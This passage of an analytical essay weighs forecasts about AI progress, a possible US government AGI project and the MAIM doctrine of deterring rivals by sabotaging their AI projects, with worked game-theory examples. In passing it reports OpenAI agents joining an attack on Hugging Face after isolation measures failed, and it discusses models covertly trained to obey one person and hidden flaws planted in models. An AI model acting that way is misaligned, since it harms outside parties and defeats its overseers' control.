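The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on another set-up with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The prediction was only that such scores were possible, so it was almost impossible to prove wrong, but the speed of the improvement is still striking. The opposite expectation, about booking flights, is just as hard to prove wrong. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help that October, so unreliability was certainly still a problem.

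The expectation about working alone was soon outdated. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither it nor the code. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

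In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Computers had checked many of the proofs, though OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Mathematics is unusually easy to check and needs no laboratory, so the manuscripts don't settle what AI will do in biology.

The last row changed because one side revised its forecasts. In the joint article, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, Lifland and colleagues thought there was about an even chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

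The shared policies don't depend on these dates. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, and both wanted independent auditors, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. METR's work at Anthropic is an example of the scrutiny they asked for, although the redactions kept it far from full disclosure.

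### Observations that would separate the two views

Many facts people cite for one view fit the other equally well. Both sides expected benchmark scores to soar, and both expected the economy to adopt AI slowly before strong AGI. After the disappointing release of GPT-5, some people moved towards the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake, because the thesis predicts slow effects even when capabilities grow fast.

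The speed of AI research as AI takes over more of it would be more informative. If the thesis is right, some remaining human or physical step should hold the work back, and the acceleration should level off. If progress at several companies kept accelerating well past a doubling, without faster growth in staff or chips, bottlenecks would be failing to limit AI research, as *AI 2027* expects. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with newer models. If reviewers accepted a series of AI-written papers without knowing who had written them, that would be hard to reconcile with the gap Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended work.

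Employment is another test of the normal technology view. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet Thompson notes that their employment and wages are still rising. A few occupations could collapse, as some did after earlier inventions, without disproving the view. It would be hard to defend if people in many fields lost their work at about the same time and found no new tasks to move into. It would also be hard to defend if hospitals or courts let AI make serious decisions unsupervised within months of a new model's release.

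Employment and productivity figures would probably change only after AI had spread through the economy. If *AI 2027* is right, a government that waited for those figures to change would be too late to act on them, so the speed of research inside AI companies is a better early warning.

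## The argument from the Manhattan Project: a US government AGI project

If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, the US government may not leave those companies in charge of the result. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would have its own effort to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He called this The Project, after the Manhattan Project. By mid-November 2026 the government had set up two bodies with "Super Intelligence" in their names, but private companies still owned the leading models and decided what to train next.

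### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument appears in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will decide military power. A lead of months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete.
2. Companies can't protect model weights and research methods from a state that makes stealing them a priority. That takes vetting, monitoring and physical protection on a scale only a government can provide.
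3. No company should command such power. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas laws, courts and long-standing norms restrain whoever controls the army.
4. Officials will take too little notice at first and then act suddenly, as they did in the Second World War and the Covid pandemic.
5. Some kind of government AGI project will therefore be under way by 2027 or 2028.

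All of this presupposes Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by about 2027. The fourth premise also relies on historical analogy. In late February 2020 few people in power took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and for months in 1941 a US committee ignored a British report that a bomb was coming. The full-scale effort began that December. But Aschenbrenner chose two cases in which the government eventually acted. Scientists have raised plenty of other alarms, about the climate for instance, without setting off a crash programme.

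He says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that a project will happen whether or not it should. But most of his reasons are reasons why it should. For example, he argues that no company should control superintelligence, which doesn't show that none will. His prediction follows only if officials agree with him and then choose a project over something milder. He argues that regulation would be too slow. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, somebody might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests look ambiguous, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights.

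Whether a government AGI project is likely and whether it would be good are separate questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project but that this didn't seem very likely on the current course, as Futurism reported. Someone else might think such a project is inevitable and dread it.

### What would count as a project

Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalisation was possible but expected something gentler. The AI companies might work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms. The AI companies would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily", as they had "voluntarily" made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a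 secure site. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian uses, much as Boeing used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner.

Such a wide range makes the forecast hard to test. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Anthropic has had a $200 million defence contract and that Claude was the first AI model authorised for classified networks. If a defence contract is enough to fulfil the forecast, then the forecast came true early, but hardly anyone would have disputed it in that form.

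A better test is whether the government decides who may train the next frontier model and who may hold its weights, which it could do without owning any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project that monopolised the necessary computing power could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else. By this test, a contractor that sells the Pentagon a model but remains free to train whatever it likes isn't part of a government project.

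### Does military importance lead to a takeover?

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI is coming and that armies will depend on it, but argues that this doesn't mean the government will take over its development. Armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, which the government buys. It protects the secrets of a stealth bomber by guarding the last few steps of production, not every power station that supplies the electricity. If AI is also a general input, which the military combines with its own data and tools, the government can guard those data and tools and leave the rest of the AI industry alone. Nuclear weapons are the exception because their only use is as weapons.

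Readers of the essay replied that AI has a choke-point that electricity lacks. A rival that steals the weights can skip the hard step of building a cluster that might cost $100 billion. This is a good reason for the government to guard the weights, but a weaker reason for it to run the research, since private companies operate US nuclear power stations under strict federal security rules.

Aschenbrenner says that security alone would make a government project necessary. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab. That is a judgement rather than a documented case. The failure of OpenAI's isolation measures in July 2026 makes it easier to believe, because a company that can't keep its own test agents apart will probably struggle against a foreign intelligence service.

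It is less clear whether a government project would keep its secrets much better. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) points out that spies passed key information from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the government could provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend, but it might have more staff and buildings than the companies it replaced, and it would give China a stronger motive to attack early. Dubach, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks that AI has no equivalent of uranium, which states could control. Rivals can also work out many of the methods without stealing them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025.

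The first premise has critics too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from an adversary with superintelligence. If he is right, AI would matter to armies much as electricity does, but a country a few months behind could still threaten nuclear retaliation, so the leading country couldn't simply dictate terms.

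### Investors, timing and secrecy

Leicht argues in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* that the prospect of a government takeover could discourage the investment that is supposed to lead up to it. If getting close to AGI makes a company a target for foreign spies, and reaching it means the government takes over, investors have little reason to fund the last stretch, and progress might stall before it alarms anybody.

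One reply is that defence contractors make good profits, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Investors don't seem to have been deterred so far. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years. Aschenbrenner himself started an investment firm, which Dubach interprets as an attempt to profit privately before the government takes over. But investors may not have expected a takeover, so we don't know what they would do if one looked likely.

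Leicht's objection about timing is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner describes early AGI as fairly easy to manage and expects superintelligence less than a year later. Officials would therefore have to be alarmed enough to act before the systems that justify the alarm exist, or they would have no time to organise a project. If merging the companies and securing the data centres took 18 months, and superintelligence came 12 months after AGI, the government would have to start six months before AGI to finish by the time superintelligence arrived. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years from the December 1941 decision to the first test.

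A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that the government could get around this by taking over what the leading company has already built, instead of building anything itself. That would be quick, but Aschenbrenner himself considers it the worst version of a government project, because foreign states may have stolen the weights by then and the officials would have no idea what they were running.

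Companies that expect a government takeover might also try to prevent one. Leicht suggests that they could understate what their models can do, or save up computing power and skip a generation of models, so that the leap comes without warning. Anthropic was more open in 2026, when it let METR study its internal data, but an official who followed only its public products would still have missed its fastest progress.

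### Does the forecast help to cause the race?

Some critics don't accept that Aschenbrenner was only describing what would happen. International relations scholars call an issue "securitised" when leaders present it as a threat to survival and their audience accepts emergency measures in response. Death tolls don't determine which issues are securitised. A bad flu season can kill thousands without leading to emergency measures, while a terrorist attack that kills dozens may lead to new police powers within weeks.

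Critics worry about whom the emergency measures would protect, and from what. Secrecy and speed look prudent, and slowing down looks reckless, if the danger is a Chinese superintelligence. But if the danger is superintelligence itself, slowing down is the obvious response and China is a possible partner. The critics' concern is that an influential essay taking the first view makes a race easier to justify in Washington, which gives China reason to respond in a way that seems to confirm the essay's argument.

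Aschenbrenner could answer that a threat doesn't go away just because people stop talking about it, and that Chinese officials can see AI progress for themselves. But Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although the idea that a race is under way has taken hold in the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. The essay's effect on policy is harder to see, because the US government has since allowed more advanced chips to reach China.

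Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this would make racing for it self-defeating. The advantage would have to come from a sudden leap, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. But a sudden leap would leave the least time to make the system safe. And if US leaders could use the system to overpower every foreign army, they could also use it on their own country, so even a successful project might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

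Espionage is another problem for the project. Rivals will keep pace if they can steal from it, and if they can't, they have a strong reason to attack it before it succeeds.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, where a higher number is better, come out like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
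|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Let p be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it should hold back whenever p is above one in nine.

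This seemingly encouraging result depends on valuing winning alone at 2. A president who thought superintelligence was easy to control, and trusted himself with it, might value winning alone at 9. He would then need to be more than 50% sure that China was holding back before he did the same. If he valued winning alone above 10, he would race regardless of what China did. The argument therefore works only on leaders who already believe that winning would be dangerous for them. Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence unless an agreement reduces the chance of China building it to below 10%.

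### One project or several

Forethought looked at what would change if all Western AGI development moved into a single project. It was very unsure, but its best guess was that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

When several companies are at the frontier, each has experts who understand the others' systems and a motive to expose wrongdoing. A single project would have few such outsiders, so a small group inside it might train the models to secretly obey one person, and nobody elsewhere would have the skill and access to find out. Competing companies also have to sell their best tools to stay in business, which gives everyone else some of the power that AI brings. A single project working closely with the White House could keep those tools to itself. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project in a fast intelligence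 explosion would decide what happened next for the whole world, including whether to hand power back.

Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power and doesn't, because its generals refuse illegal orders and the country's institutions have lasted for centuries. He adds that we don't keep nuclear weapons safe by giving several companies their own arsenals. This is a serious argument against leaving superintelligence to chief executives. But those institutions have lasted while a coup has required the cooperation of thousands of people. An army of AI systems that obeyed whoever ran the project would remove that safeguard, unless somebody had designed them to refuse illegal orders too.

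One advantage of a single project is that American companies would no longer race one another. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. The project could also be very fast. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that just pooling the country's AI chips would move the growth of training runs forward by about a year. By the end of 2027, a larger effort could reach a training scale that Epoch had otherwise thought possible by the end of the decade. In its peak year, this effort would cost a smaller share of GDP than NASA did during the Apollo programme.

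Going faster could help the United States to slow down later, because a six-month pause would erase a three-month lead but not a two-year one. Forethought doubts that this would work. China would probably centralise its own research in response, and a project that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China would be hard to stop when it was close to winning.

The balance depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thinks it is 50%, and believes that one project could pause where five companies couldn't, might accept a greater risk of a coup. There are also intermediate options. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and several allied democracies, which would train frontier models at one site. With several governments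 making the decisions, it would be harder for a single president to misuse the project, and other countries might find it less threatening than a purely national one. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share slightly weaker models with private companies to adapt and sell.

### What the government did

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. A year later President Trump's order for the Genesis Mission used similar language. The order put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science, but it did not put the government in charge of companies' frontier models.

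Other decisions went the opposite way. By late May 2026, Dubach found, AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition. Nor had the administration created a project using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry in the name of national defence. It had scrapped a Biden-era rule on exporting AI chips and announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China if the government received a 25% cut. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to restrict such chips because they were vital to national security.

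Talk of nationalisation increased in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over how the military could use Claude. Futurism took the dispute as a sign that the government had begun taking what it wanted from the tech industry instead of asking for it. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry which destroyed white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military would end up nationalised. The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was an early dress rehearsal for nationalisation. However, the department would hardly have needed to argue over terms of use with a company it ran. It was trying to get its way as a customer, which is a weaker form of control than nationalisation.

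Public ownership can also mean much less than a government-run AGI project. If the Treasury took a 10% stake in an AI company, taxpayers would share in the profits, but the stake alone wouldn't let officials stop a training run or decide who could see the weights.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is almost the reverse of The Project, because it leaves the companies to supervise themselves.

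The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is harder to classify. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. An intelligence chief could plausibly run a secret AGI programme. But Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the Force was also going to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, which sounds more like ordinary policymaking.

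### After the midterm elections

On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Justice Department announced a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, organised crime and fraud (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). It will work with Clayton's Force. The task force offers the kind of government help with security that Aschenbrenner thought essential, but prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken the law, and the models stay in private hands.

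On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and would help states that wanted to get rich from it. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* also lists three proposals Democrats plan to make when they take over in January, none of which would create a government project: independent safety assessments of advanced AI, clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm, and protection against rising electricity costs from data centres.

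Democrats also can't pass them alone if Trump objects. They had at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with some races undecided, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes, and Democrats couldn't reach those numbers even by winning all the remaining races.

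### Which premises have held up

The first premise, that a superintelligence would make nuclear deterrence obsolete, can't be tested yet because nobody has built one. Officials now talk about superintelligence, but that doesn't show the premise is true.

The second claim has gained some support, mostly from the companies' own security lapses. The case for strong government help with security is better than it was in 2024, but the case for a single government project is not, because nobody has yet made a proper attempt to secure several companies and failed.

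The third premise is a moral judgement, so events can't prove it, but they show how far officials share it. The Defense Department objected to a company setting limits on military use, while the White House was content in September to let companies oversee themselves.

The fourth premise has held up worst so far. Aschenbrenner expected an early demonstration of dangerous AI, such as autonomous hacking of critical systems, to change the mood in Washington. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, and the main response from the White House was a voluntary accord. The new Force and task force show that officials became somewhat more alert to the danger, but they didn't respond with emergency powers or enormous sums of money. A defender could fairly say that Hugging Face is not a critical system like the power grid, and that the wartime government also hesitated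 for two years.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion could still prove right, because his deadline is the end of 2028. Until then, however, a Democratic Congress will share power with a Republican president. Either Congress would have to fund a vast project under an administration it may be investigating, or Trump would have to take control of companies whose growth he has promised to encourage. Proof that China had stolen a leading model's weights might change their minds, and Aschenbrenner thought it fairly likely that such a discovery would help trigger the project.

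## Deterrence theory: threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, predicted that China and Russia would not let the United States finish a government project to build superintelligence. They expected rivals to sabotage any project that came too close to succeeding, and thought the prospect of sabotage might deter every country from trying. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

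### Why success and failure both threaten a rival

The argument centres on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. A country that kept control of one might develop weapons that overwhelmed everyone else's defences, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control, it might release an AI that threatened everyone, including its allies. A Chinese official therefore has reason to stop an American recursion even without knowing which outcome to expect. Promises of peaceful use wouldn't reassure him much, because a country with that much power could break them with few consequences.

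A worried state could respond in steps, starting with espionage, then covert cyberattacks to disrupt the rival's work, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Each step signals more alarm than the last and gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a national crash programme like Aschenbrenner's Project would typically end in extreme escalation.

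*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM is already the default, for several reasons. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies' security is lax, the chip supply chain is fragile, and intelligence services already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. According to a 2025 report that circulated in the White House, all the new US data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

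All this is good evidence that states could sabotage one another's AI projects, but much weaker evidence that they would. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's leading AI project for fear of superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes predicting that threats of sabotage will hold back AI development from recommending that people try to bring this about, since someone could expect such threats and still think they are a terrible way to manage the risk.

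Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose ways to make the standoff safer. States would tell one another which activities would provoke sabotage and how their responses would escalate. Companies would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also develop ways to check what a data centre is doing, such as AI-assisted inspections, so that nobody attacks one that is only running a chatbot.

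Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, who can't be deterred this way because they have no large AI project to threaten. The third, competitiveness, aims to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces with AI, and includes making AI chips at home.

Nonproliferation and deterrence partly conflict. Companies have to guard model weights closely to keep them from terrorists, but deterrence works only if rival states can see into a project and disable it. A rival could still cut the power to a data centre whose weights are secure. But Delaney notes that anyone who favours MAIM might want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, which would also make it easier for foreign states to steal the weights.

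### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements work quite differently. In the nuclear standoff, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The rival's whole country | The rival's AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival reaches superintelligence |
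| Kind of threat | Retaliation | Prevention |
| Trigger | An attack nobody could miss | Research progress, which is gradual and partly hidden |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that stay open to attack |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify something better |

Timing is the most important difference. A nuclear power that is unsure whether its rival will attack can usually wait, because it will still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose the ability to respond, so uncertainty can push it towards attacking.

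Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, since sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone can trace it. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply holds for stopping a project, but they also want early, mild sabotage to serve as a warning. Because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, a company may blame the failure on a bug, fix it and carry on without recognising the warning.

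### What a state can know before it strikes

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China can't watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less hardware. Spies would have to follow a dozen or more companies, some with several sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than analysts could interpret it. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for an attempt to rush to superintelligence.

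A state's decision to strike can depend heavily on the quality of its intelligence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state would lose 100 units of whatever it values if its rival broke out to superintelligence, and would lose 20 by striking first. It strikes when the chance of a breakout is above 20%, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than 20. Without any warning, it puts the chance at 5%. Its spies detect 80% of real breakouts but sometimes raise false alarms.

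In 1,000 such situations, a breakout would be coming in 50, and the spies would detect 40 of those. If they also raise the alarm in 20% of the 950 harmless cases, they add 190 false alarms. Only 40 of the 230 alarms (17%) are then real, so the state holds back. If the false alarm rate is 10% instead, 40 of 135 alarms (30%) are real, and the state strikes.

Better intelligence alone has led the state to attack where it would have held back, even though the rival has done nothing different, and 95 of those 135 attacks would hit a project that wasn't about to break out. If false alarms occurred in only 1% of harmless cases, the state would strike about 50 times and be wrong about 10 times. Intelligence therefore has to be very good before mistaken attacks become rare, and a modest improvement on poor intelligence can make them more likely.

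Leaders' prior beliefs matter just as much. A state whose initial estimate was 10% instead of 5% would strike even with the poorer spies, because an alarm would raise its estimate to 31%. A state that started at 1% wouldn't strike even with the better spies, because an alarm would raise its estimate only to about 7%. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, developed a framework for this kind of risk. Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, summarized a RAND paper on the same question as finding that the danger of war rises if people believe in powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but would also lead states to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

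Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that any race to superintelligence would suffer from poor visibility, and that MAIM would reduce the problem through inspections and regular talks. States would certainly spy on one another without MAIM, but a doctrine of sabotage makes a misreading more dangerous, since governments would have attacks ready and a justification for using them. METR's experience at Anthropic also supports Arnold. Even after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would rarely have such good access, and it would be judging a company that wanted to mislead it.

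### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research as an activity that would justify sabotage, and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people. But a company may move from assisted to fully autonomous research in small steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads part of its AI research. Nobody has said whether a rival should act when that share reaches 50%, 90% or 100%. Delaney points out that the United States could add capacity gradually, so that China never saw a sudden change big enough to provoke a response.

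Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

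These examples show that vague threats can deter, but the rival in each case could easily forgo the action. A country may believe it would lose a great deal by giving up a lead in AI, so it has more reason to test how far it can go. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises another source of confusion, which is whether companies and their scientists become legal targets in wartime once an army depends on their models. Governments could disagree about this even if they agreed on a technical threshold.

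David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the line comes too late, because a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Davidson and Houlden's simulations fall in between, allowing for years of progress within four months. That may be enough time for a government that has already decided what to do, but it is very little if the government still has to confirm the intelligence, consult its allies and try a milder response first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits, which would answer Abecassis's objection if states agreed to them.

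### What a strike would leave behind

If an attack destroyed a company's data centre, the company could restart on other hardware, using copies of its weights kept elsewhere and methods its researchers remember. Hendrycks and Khoja's case relies on that hardware being scarce. They think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even self-improvement driven by better software needs chips to run the AI researchers. So a successful attack would probably delay the rival, and for longer if it had few spare data centres, but it wouldn't undo years of progress.

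Delaney adds that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so. If US commanders no longer trusted their AI, the surviving copies would be less useful for war.

The target can also prepare by spreading its training over many sites or moving it underground. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that this would slow the racer down. That may be true at first, but the protection lasts once it is built. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by August 2026 proven technology was enough to build data centres that protect running models from advanced state attackers. These centres are for using models rather than training them, so they wouldn't protect a recursion's training runs, though they would make some covert sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage,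 deterrence would rest only on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Whether the threat would deter or provoke

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country, because it loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If the country has even a 10% chance of avoiding sabotage, it may as well try. The threat deters only if a failed attempt leaves the country worse off than not trying.

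Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a failed attempt still harms the racer, which has to spend heavily on protection and faces steadily harsher measures. They add that MAIM could still be useful against a rival that raced regardless, because it could steer that rival away from the riskiest methods and because the rival's refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of threats as a way to slow a race, but it is a more modest claim than saying that no superpower could win.

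Rehman and colleagues also worried that a state might attack too early based on poor intelligence, and they called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country seeking complete dominance is the aggressor, and that a country threatening to stop it is acting in self-defence. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of stopping a rival by other means.

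The victim's government will care less about whether the attack counts as self-defence than about having been attacked. A company may describe the project as medical research, and its government may sincerely believe it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, and they expect crises to become more dangerous if leaders have to make quick decisions while coping with large amounts of data from AI.

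Arnold describes how each side might expect the other to attack as soon as it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so decide to attack first. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a regime of mutual sabotage a possible default but doubts that it would be stable, and prefers a global halt. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the regime will hold for some years, though they don't claim that it would last forever. They also hope that mutual vulnerability will give both sides a reason to accept inspections. They argue that wary states would be unlikely to accept a halt without some means of detecting and stopping cheats.

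### What game theory adds

Several researchers have modelled the race mathematically. In a prisoner's dilemma model from RAND, two countries each choose whether to speed up AGI development, weighing the advantage of being first against risks such as losing control. If the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, neither country gains by speeding up alone, so mutual restraint is stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analysed a series of games and likewise found that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

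Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much gloomier result. Two countries are already racing, and one of them deploys AGI first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each country if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

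The damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad a failure would be. For example, if V and D are 100, π is one half and I is 10, deploying is worth −10 and waiting −50. If D rises to 1,000, they are worth −460 and −500, so deploying is still better by 40. Tan calls the range of values in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as D grows. In the nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that waits survives, so greater destruction makes it more reluctant to attack.

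Tan also considers a country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The danger then gives that country a reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance, a D of 100 adds 20 to the value of going first.

In the example, a country that waits loses 50 only because its rival deploys anyway. If both countries held back, neither would lose anything. Tan rules this out by assuming that the race is under way and the rival will accelerate, whereas RAND's players choose before the race begins. The two models reach different results mainly because of this assumption, so neither establishes which situation the United States and China are in.

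Neither model tests MAIM directly, because Tan's players can't sabotage each other and RAND's choose only whether to accelerate. Adding sabotage to the example changes the result. Suppose each country could stop the other's deployment 90% of the time, with no loss to itself. Deploying would still be worth −10, but waiting would now be worth −5, since the rival would succeed only a tenth of the time, so both would wait. With these payoffs, sabotage has to work more than 80% of the time for both to wait. The size of the catastrophe still makes no difference. The two countries would hold back because they would probably be wasting their money.

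Tan suggests sharing the prize, because the gain from going first would almost disappear if the country that came second received nearly half the value. But it would be hard to make anyone believe that promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading country might reassure others, for example by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, or by limiting who can use the AI and for what. Delaney thinks such commitments might help a little, but it is hard to see what would hold a country to them once nobody could pressure it.

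### From Stuxnet to the strikes on Amazon

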